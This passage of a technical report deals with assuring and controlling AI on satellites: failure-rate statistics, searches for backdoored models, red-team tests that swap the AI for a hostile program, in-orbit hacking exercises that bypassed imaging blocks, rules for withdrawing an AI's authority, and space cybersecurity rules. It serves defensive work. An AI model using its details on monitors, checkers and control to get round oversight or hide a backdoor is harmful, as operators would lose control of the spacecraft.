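At the August test's rate of 189 commands a day, a scheduler makes 3,000 decisions in 16 days, and a failure rate of 0.1% would still allow a failure about every five days. To support a claim of less than one failure a year, the scheduler would need to make about 207,000 decisions without a failure, which would take three years at that rate. One failure in the first 3,000 decisions raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.16%. If engineers then fix the model, they have to start counting again because it is now a different model.

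The decisions also have to be independent, and on a spacecraft they often aren't. A network that issues one torque command a second produces 3,000 in 50 minutes, about half an orbit, and most are nearly identical to the one before. If a scheduler's decisions come in groups of ten that succeed or fail together, 3,000 of them count as only 300, and the bound rises to 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how much such dependence weakens a claim. Engineers can reduce the problem by spreading the tests over different seasons, battery levels and customers.

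Operators mostly want to know how long they can trust the AI from now on. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called *confidence bootstrapping*, which ties each stage of deployment to the predicted chance of operating without failure for a limited time ahead. In a simple version that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next $m$ decisions succeed after $n$ clean ones is

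$$P=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After 3,000 decisions without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the next 158, or 20 hours of work, will all succeed. If they do, the following period can be eight decisions longer. Because trust grows this slowly, there is good reason to start with actions whose failure would lose an image rather than the satellite.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) notes that civil aviation researchers ran into this limit in the 1990s and concluded that confidence in extremely high safety has to come partly from evidence other than observed safe operation. For a spacecraft, much of that evidence comes from the checks outside the AI. If the AI fails in at most one decision in 1,000 and the checker misses one bad command in 100, a harmful command gets through at most once in 100,000 decisions, or about once every 18 months. This holds only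 if the two fail independently, so it doesn't cover a false sensor reading that causes both to fail.

### Why an attacker can ignore the failure rate

The inputs that make a program fail form its *failure region*. Random tests drawn from normal operation estimate how often normal inputs fall in that region. Suppose one input in a million triggers a failure. The chance that 3,000 random tests find it is 0.3%, but an attacker who knows the input and can supply it will succeed every time, however often the program has worked correctly in normal operation.

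A backdoor is the extreme case, because someone has chosen to make the model fail under conditions that tests are unlikely to include. Kotowski and colleagues designed ESA's competition to simulate a security check of an updated model before it goes into use. The winning method took 13 hours for all 45 models, or about 17 minutes each, which is practical for an operator. But they warn that such searches scale badly to triggers of unknown length. One of the 45 models had no trigger, to test for false alarms, and it puzzled many teams, so operators should also test their own audit tools on a clean model.

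### Security tests for the whole system

Since ordinary operation says so little about attacks, a separate team should attack the system deliberately. Most of this work belongs on a ground replica, which the team can damage and repair:

| Test | What the team does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the replica | Starts with the access of one insider, supplier or payload | It gains no authority beyond that access. |
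| Malformed commands | Sends the checker large numbers of damaged, outdated and out-of-range messages | The checker rejects all of them and keeps running, or blocks everything if it stops. |
| False sensor data | Shifts one measurement at a time, both suddenly and slowly | The replica's true state stays within its limits. |
| Compromised AI | Replaces the AI with a program written to do harm | It can't cause permanent damage before operators could respond. |
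| Loss of contact | Cuts the link until the AI's permissions expire | The replica is charged, stable and obedient when contact returns. |
| Recovery drill | Leaves a changed setting or model for the staff on duty to find | They restore a known state in the planned time, using only the recovery keys and stored software. |

In the test with false sensor data, the team has to judge the result by the simulator's true state, because the replica's own telemetry may look perfect while the simulated camera burns out.

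A short program that sends the worst permitted command at the worst moment can stand in for the compromised AI. It is easier to write than a real poisoned model and tests the limits harder. It also fills a gap, since neither CAPSTONE nor STARS has publicly shown a safeguard stopping a bad command in orbit. Once a satellite is in orbit, operators can have the AI's computer propose a harmless command that the policy forbids, such as a 121-second image where the limit is 120 seconds, and confirm that the checker rejects it.

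### What public exercises have found

The closest example to a compromised onboard AI is an exercise on OPS-SAT, an ESA test satellite on which outside teams could run their own software. ESA reports that a team from Thales Alenia Space uploaded software that looked harmless but introduced a weakness, which the team later used to reach the satellite's normally closed control layer. The team replaced a camera image and turned the satellite away from its intended direction. ESA then restored the software to an earlier safe state, and nothing on the satellite was damaged.

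The exercise showed that a guest program could escape its boundary and move the spacecraft, which is the danger that an AI from an outside supplier poses, and that recovery worked. It didn't test detection, because ESA knew about the attack in advance and supervised throughout. The Thales team had inside information and had rehearsed on an identical ground copy, so the result doesn't show how hard the attack would be without those advantages. ESA says that it has closed this route and that none of its other satellites lets outsiders run software. The team presented the results in 2023.

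In August 2023, five teams in the Hack-A-Sat contest competed to break into Moonlighter, a CubeSat that the Aerospace Corporation and the US Space Force's Space Systems Command built as a target. Earlier rounds had used ground hardware and simulations. Breaking Defense's *Italian team wins Space Force's first on-orbit Hack-A-Sat contest* (2023) lists two tasks directly relevant to command limits. Teams had to make the satellite photograph a target of their choice and bypass its blocks on photographing certain places. The article names the winners but not the tasks they completed, so it doesn't show how well the blocks worked.

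Moonlighter's designers limited what an attack could do. The satellite has no propulsion, according to AFRL's *Hack-A-Sat’s Moonlighter satellite deploys to low earth orbit*. ESA's exercise was similarly protected because it took place entirely in working memory, which a reset clears. Operators who test security in orbit should make sure that the worst result is reversible.

The US Space Force has since used Moonlighter for the Moonlight Defender exercise, in which attackers and defenders worked together to learn from each other. This is good training for defenders, but an unannounced drill is a better test of whether they notice an intrusion. Europe held its own contest in orbit in November 2025, on D-Orbit's ION spacecraft with support from ESA. Jenkins (2025) reports in *Europe hosts first in-orbit satellite cybersecurity competition* that the finalists had to interpret real telemetry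 and find weaknesses in working systems. ISS Tracker's *D-Orbit and mhackeroni conduct in-orbit cybersecurity competition* calls it the first live contest of its kind with more than one satellite.

Small operators may soon be able to rehearse without a satellite of their own. CybExer, which has a commercial interest in the project, describes a planned ESA cyber range where a manufacturer could test command authentication and an operator could practise responding to lost telemetry and recovering control.

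### When to promote the AI and when to demote it

Operators should extend the AI's authority one type of action at a time. Whitney and Melville expect operators to trust some categories of decision before others, and note that engineers will have to split the model's functions so that each can gain authority separately. On the imaging satellite, the scheduler could first reorder images, then take them, and only later turn the satellite, while operators keep control of burns.

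NASA used smaller stages for AEGIS, software that chooses science targets for its Mars rovers. According to Hobbs and colleagues, operators let AEGIS do more and more of the planning steps before they allowed it to perform the activity itself.

An action type should advance only if the same version of the model has met the pass condition for its current stage, the security tests have found no open fault that affects it, and operators have recently tested the fallback in orbit. Two people outside the development team should sign the decision. As with the switch to the fallback, one operator is enough to reverse it, and some events should do so automatically:

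| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The checker rejects more than 1% of an action type's proposals in a week | That type returns to advice |
| A command causes harm, or would have if a safeguard had not stopped it | All types return to shadow mode |
| The onboard model and its copy on the ground give different answers to the same input | The flight software disconnects the AI until engineers find the cause |
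| A sensor fails, or the satellite takes on a new kind of work | The affected types return to advice |
| Operators miss a planted error | All promotions stop until the approval process works again |
| The model, its settings or the code that prepares its inputs changes | The new version starts in shadow mode |

The last rule covers input code because LIME's misplaced columns came from that code, not from the model. The rule should also cover any shortcut for updates. After each cycle, LIME's container checks a folder for files with certain names, which can replace the model or rewrite what the container does. This made repairs after launch much easier. On a satellite whose AI has command authority, anyone who could write to that folder could change the AI, unless the signed update procedure protected the shortcut.

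### A new model needs new evidence

A model update can change the AI's answer to any input, so the old model's clean record doesn't automatically apply to the new one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example with self-driving cars. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and engineers are 80% confident that the new one is at least as safe. They need another 69 million miles to claim with 95% confidence that the new version is 100 times safer than human drivers, because the old record, however good, can't remove the 20% doubt about whether it applies.

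Engineers can reduce that doubt by giving both models the same inputs. If the models agree on 2,990 of 3,000 recorded decisions, engineers only have to examine the other ten. *Flight Demonstration of On Orbit Model Adaptation* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind in orbit, on the nanosatellite SpIRIT. A team updated a cloud detector and ran both versions on the same images. They measured the chance that the detector ranks a cloudy image above a clear one, and the update raised this score by 0.510. Since the score can't exceed 1, the original must have scored 0.49 or less, which is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The update was clearly worthwhile, and the comparison also showed that the original model performed badly on those images.

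The new model also has to go through the security tests again, because this comparison wouldn't reveal a backdoor. The trial run in the update procedure then has to cover 3,000 new decisions, which takes 16 days, so an operator who uploaded a new model every two weeks would never finish a trial.

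## Apply the existing space cybersecurity standards and rules

An operator whose AI has passed every test still has to satisfy customers and regulators, who judge spacecraft against documents written mostly for satellites without AI. Some of these documents are law, others bind only companies that have signed a contract, and several are optional advice. A supplier's claim to "follow" one of them may therefore mean very little.

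### Which documents bind which missions

| Document | Missions it covers | Is it binding? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Policy Directive 5 (SPD-5) | US government and commercial space systems | No; it sets out principles | Dates from 2020 |
| NASA's *Space Security Best Practices Guide* | NASA missions, and any partner or company that wants to use it | Only if a contract cites it | First edition 2023 |
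| NIST's space profiles | Commercial satellites, ground systems, navigation services and hybrid networks | No | Several separate profiles |
| CNSSP-12, the US national-security space policy | Systems that support national-security missions, including commercial ones | Yes, for agencies; for companies through contracts | Under review since a 2025 order |
| IEEE 3536-2026 | Any | Only if a contract or regulator cites it | Active |
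| IEEE P3349 | Any | No | Still a project |
| ECSS standards | ESA missions and many other European ones | When the customer's contract applies them | Operability standard revised in 2025 |
| NIS2 directive | Mainly medium-sized and large operators of ground infrastructure in the EU | Yes, through national law | In force |
| EU Space Act | EU operators, and some others that serve EU customers | Not yet | Under negotiation |

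Most of the American documents are voluntary for commercial satellites. SPD-5, which the White House issued in September 2020, recommends that owners and operators have plans to ensure that "operators or automated control center systems can retain or recover positive control" of their spacecraft. NIST's profiles apply its general Cybersecurity Framework to particular kinds of space system. Industrial Cyber's *New NIST IR 8270 document addresses cybersecurity risk management* describes the framework as non-regulatory and its scope in IR 8270 as limited to commercial spacecraft that the US government does not own, operate, control or lease.

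Government missions are subject to stricter rules. NASA's own programmes must follow NASA-STD-1006A, while the *Best Practices Guide* is only advisory. CNSSP-12 can apply to a commercial operator that sells its services to a national-security mission, even if it built the satellite for other customers.

These terms may become stricter. In January 2025, the White House's Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity*, directed NASA and two other civil agencies to review the requirements in their space contracts, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *Cybersecurity Executive Order Includes Direction on Space Systems*. The order survived the change of president, and Lauryn Williams, a former White House cyber official, told Inside Cybersecurity that President Trump's order of 6 June 2025 kept the protection of space systems a priority. But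 a review doesn't bind any company until its results are written into a contract. The Cipher Brief's *The Biden Administration Left Space Vulnerable to Cyberattack* objects that the order covers only federal systems and that President Biden never designated space systems as critical infrastructure.

**IEEE has published one of two companion standards for space cybersecurity.** In May 2025 the Aerospace Corporation (2025) complained that such standards were slow to appear and lagged behind the threat. On 24 July 2026 IEEE published 3536-2026, which defines a "component-level technical design process" (IEEE, 2026). Its companion, P3349, is still listed as a project. It is to define the controls themselves, with modules for the ground system, the space vehicle, the link and the layer that integrates them. Gregory Falco, who wrote *Why is Space Cybersecurity Unique?* with Thummala and Rice, chairs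 the group behind both. Until P3349 is published, a supplier that cites 3536 is mainly describing how it designed the spacecraft, and a reviewer still has to ask which controls are on board.

**In Europe, how much of ECSS applies depends on the contract.** A customer can *tailor* an ECSS standard by deleting or changing requirements that don't suit the mission. A satellite can therefore comply fully with its contract even if the customer has deleted the rule on separate arm and execute commands. The reviewer needs the tailored version and the reason for each deletion.

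NIS2 is the only general cybersecurity law in the table that already applies. It requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, including access control, supply-chain security and plans to keep operating after an incident. Its entry for space names operators of ground-based infrastructure, so it covers the control centre that uploads an AI's goals more clearly than the satellite that carries the AI. Operators must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. If the flight software disconnects the AI because of a suspected intrusion, operators may have to report the incident before they know whether an attacker or a faulty model caused it.

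**The EU Space Act would cover more operators, but it isn't law.** The Commission sent its proposal to the Parliament and the Council on 26 June 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026). The US Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026) lists scope, dual-use activities and governance among the issues that member states had not settled. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* reports that the Parliament's industry committee backed its own version in November by 72 votes to one and wants the measures to come within NIS2. The committee's exemption for small companies applies to the environmental rules, so start-ups may still have to meet the cybersecurity rules.

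Teleborsa's *Spazio, Urso incontra Kubilius a Bruxelles* (2026) reports that on 3 December, Italy's space minister and the EU's space commissioner were still discussing the negotiations. The next day, member states agreed a position on a different proposal, about the EU's space agency, according to Europa Press' *Los 27 acuerdan mejorar la capacidad de respuesta ante amenazas*.

The law firm Hogan Lovells finds significant differences between the three institutions on cybersecurity. Under the Council's compromise text, operators already covered by NIS2 would get space-specific rules under that directive. Others, including certain research organisations and non-EU operators with a link to the EU, would have direct duties under the Space Act, according to *EU Space Act vs NIS2* by the law firm E+H. A university that flies an experimental AI on a CubeSat could therefore have duties that it doesn't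 have under NIS2. It would be sensible to plan for these duties, but the Act is still a draft and should not be cited as a current requirement.

### Do any of them cover a learned model?

These documents contain few rules about neural networks. The voluntary guidance is not binding, and neither is the Space Act until it becomes law. ISO's *Space systems — Cybersecurity management requirements and recommendations* (2024) sets out a common approach to security engineering but, by its own description, leaves out detailed requirements. The public summary of IEEE 3536 doesn't mention learned models, though a reviewer should check the full standard before concluding that it omits them.

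NIS2 applies to an AI on the operator's network as it does to everything else there, but its list of measures includes none specific to learned models and sets no failure rate for them. CNSSP-12 was last revised in 2018, long before the recent flight tests, so an agency that wants terms for an onboard AI would do best to write them into the contract.

The ECSS operability standard has the most useful rules, because it covers autonomous functions of any kind. For example, its rule that a disabled function stays off applies whether engineers wrote the function by hand or trained it. But the standard doesn't cover how training can go wrong. ECSS published a machine learning handbook in 2024, but ECSS handbooks only give guidance, so a customer who wants to make any of it binding has to put it in the contract.

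SPD-5 covers **AI-generated commands** less well than it first appears to. It mentions automated systems at the control centre only as a means of recovering the spacecraft, not as a possible source of the problem. It defines positive control as assurance that the spacecraft executes only commands from an authorised source, in the proper order and at the intended time. An onboard AI with delegated authority is an authorised source. If it drains the battery with authentic commands issued in the right order and on time, the operator still has positive control by this definition but may lose the satellite.

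**Changes to delegated authority** are the clearest gap. Under general change-control rules, an operator would record that someone uploaded a new limit. But SPD-5, NIS2 and the ECSS operability standard do not specify what evidence the operator needs before raising an AI's burn limit from 1 to 2 cm/s, or who has to agree. The military authority architecture would put such thresholds into doctrine, but it is only a proposal, so for now operators have to write these rules themselves.

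### The AI as a user and as a program

An operator can apply existing controls to an AI in two ways. One is to treat it as a *user* with its own account, key and permissions, which the operator can revoke. The other is to treat it as software under *configuration control*, so that nobody may change it without approval, a new version number and new tests. Both are worth doing, but neither is enough alone, as a week of problems on the imaging satellite shows.

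If engineers install a new model under the scheduler's existing account, someone who reviews accounts will see the same name, key and permissions, even though a different model is now using them.

On Tuesday, operators raise the limit from 5 images per orbit to 50. The model hasn't changed, so its fingerprint still matches. But 50 images of two minutes each take longer than the 95-minute orbit, so the camera may now run without a break. If the charge reading stuck at a high value, the 40-watt camera would use 63 of the battery's 80 watt-hours in one orbit.

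On Wednesday, that reading does stick, and the scheduler's commands are wrong even though the account is valid, the model is the approved version and nobody has changed the limits since Tuesday.

The operator can deal with Monday and Tuesday by attaching authority to a combination of things:

$$\text{authority} = P\big(\text{key},\; H(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{settings} \,\|\, \text{input code}),\; \text{policy version}\big).$$

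$H$ is the cryptographic hash that also protects model updates, and $P$ is a signed table in memory that the AI can't write to. At startup and after every change, the flight software calculates the hash and searches $P$ for an entry with the same key, hash and policy version. If it finds one, the AI gets the permissions listed there until they expire. If it finds none, the AI runs in shadow mode. Monday's model would start without authority, and Tuesday's policy would need a new entry with two signatures.

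The previous model's entry should stay valid in case of a rollback, and one operator should be able to tighten a limit without a second signature.

Neither view covers Wednesday's failure. User accounts and version numbers record who issued a command and with what software, but an authorized AI running the correct software can still have an incorrect estimate of the spacecraft's battery state.

### Map the existing controls to an onboard AI

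The documents remain useful, because most of their controls work on an AI after some translation. The last column lists what an operator should add to the project's own requirements:

| Control | What carries over | What needs reinterpretation | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Authenticated command links (SPD-5) and access control (NIS2): the AI gets its own account and key | A program can't use a second login factor as a person does; the approved model's hash can take its place | A rule that a new model doesn't inherit the old one's permissions |
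| Least privilege | The general security rule that users get only the access their task needs | A permission has to cover the size and timing of a command and the spacecraft's state | Running totals for thrust and energy, and an expiry date |
| Separation | Segregated ground networks (SPD-5) | The AI and its checker need different measurements as well as separate memory | A test that one false reading can't mislead both |
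| Integrity | Signed software and change control | The controlled items include training data, the simulator, settings and input code | A pass mark for learned behaviour, and a search for backdoors |
| Logging | Protected records of who did what, and when | Each entry also needs the AI's inputs, goals, model version and policy version | Enough reserved downlink to send the inputs |
| Recovery | Recovery of positive control (SPD-5), continuity plans (NIS2) and safe mode (ECSS) | Recovery has to begin without operators and last until they can respond | Conditions under which the AI loses its authority, and who may restore it |
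| Supply chain | Trusted suppliers (SPD-5) and supplier security (NIS2) | Datasets, simulators and pretrained models count as supplied parts | A buyer's right to the provenance record and the clean parent model |

The integrity and separation rows are the easiest to get wrong. An auditor used to conventional flight software may check only that the signature is valid. Two computers can also look independent on a block diagram when both read the same faulty sensor.

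NIST's profile for hybrid satellite networks covers systems whose parts have different owners. Under the profile, an organisation that connects to a system it doesn't trust has to "understand and bind the inherited risk", according to Industrial Cyber's *NCCoE releases final NIST IR 8441 HSN Profile document*. For an AI from an outside supplier, binding the risk means setting limits that hold even if everything the supplier claims about the model is false.

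### What the industry objects to

The White House's *Space System Cybersecurity* (2025) collects the industry's complaints about security rules. It draws on five American workshops and one international meeting with about 300 people from 125 companies. The report records what participants believed and doesn't estimate any costs, so it shows what they objected to but not how large those problems are.

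Cost is a recurring concern. Small companies told the White House that they must prove to investors that their business is viable, and that security competes with the mission itself for funding. Many companies employ staff just to track and translate standards, and would rather spend that time on exercises and penetration tests, in which a friendly team tries to break in. Some warned that overly specific requirements could slow design and raise prices.

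An onboard AI adds to this burden, but some of the most valuable controls on it are cheap if engineers include them early. An expiry date or a weekly thrust budget takes a few lines of code and a counter. A separate processor with its own power switch costs far more and can't be added after launch.

**Legacy spacecraft** are a harder problem. Many satellites have operated for decades beyond their design life, and their builders rarely considered cybersecurity. Companies asked the government not to impose requirements on satellites already in orbit. That is reasonable for an old satellite that keeps doing its original job, but not when an operator adds an AI to it, because the operator is then choosing to create a new risk. If the old computer can't isolate the AI from the flight software, the AI should stay on the ground.

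The companies also object that most government guidance suits office computers better than spacecraft. They have to work out for themselves how a control for a server applies in orbit, and they find that ordinary intrusion detectors are too inaccurate and use too many resources for a satellite. The false-alarm calculation for the imaging satellite supports their concern about detectors. A rule that simply required an intrusion detector could make a satellite less reliable.

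Yet the same companies almost unanimously asked for harmonised minimum standards instead of more documents. Many wanted rules with "teeth", and both large and small firms accepted that companies mostly won't apply minimum requirements consistently unless government contracts include them. The official who led the workshops writes in Lawfare that the January 2025 order addressed some of the concerns, but that the report identified many more across the industry.

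Tailored profiles are a good answer to much of this, although the White House report doesn't propose them in those terms. A *profile* selects goals from a common list and adapts them to one kind of mission. NIST's hybrid-network profile already does this, covering only what is specific to those networks and referring readers to other profiles for the rest.

For an onboard AI, every mission could share one goal: a compromised AI must not be able to cause permanent harm before operators can respond. The means would differ:

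| Mission | A proportionate way to meet the goal |
|---|---|
| One-year CubeSat with no thruster, where a network controls attitude | Rotation and wheel-speed limits outside the network, a short timer on each experiment and a hardware switch for the AI's power |
| Imaging satellite that operators may need 4.2 hours to reach | Command checker, running budgets, permissions that expire and a fallback schedule |
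| Geostationary satellite in constant view | Operators approve individual plans; a filter on the satellite still checks any direct control of the wheels |
| Old satellite that can't isolate an AI | A planner on the ground with its own account, whose plans people approve |

The CubeSat doesn't need a thrust budget and the old satellite doesn't need new hardware, but a reviewer can ask both operators the same question. Operators could use tailoring to remove controls they find inconvenient, so each deletion should come with a written reason based on the spacecraft's design, such as "no thruster". If a control is left out because it is too expensive, the reviewer has to reduce the AI's authority until the mission meets the goal without that control.

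### What to request before approving command authority

An approval should cover one type of action, one version of the model and one version of the policy. If the operator can't supply an item below, that action type should stay at the advice stage. The reviewer should request:

- a list of the laws, contract terms and standards that apply, with the edition of each and the reason for every tailored requirement;
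- the signed authority policy, with the calculation behind each limit and the longest time operators may need to respond;
- the AI's accounts, keys and write permissions, with a demonstration on the replica that it can't change its own limits, monitors or log;
- the model's provenance record, its clean parent if it has one, and proof that the hash on board matches the version that engineers tested;
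- results from replacing the AI with a hostile program and from falsifying each important sensor, judged by the simulator's true state;
- the complete shadow-mode record, including inputs and failures, with the upper bound on the failure rate that it supports;
- a recent test in orbit of the power cut and the fallback, and the detector's measured false-alarm rate;
- the names of the people who can widen the AI's authority, and the events that withdraw it automatically.
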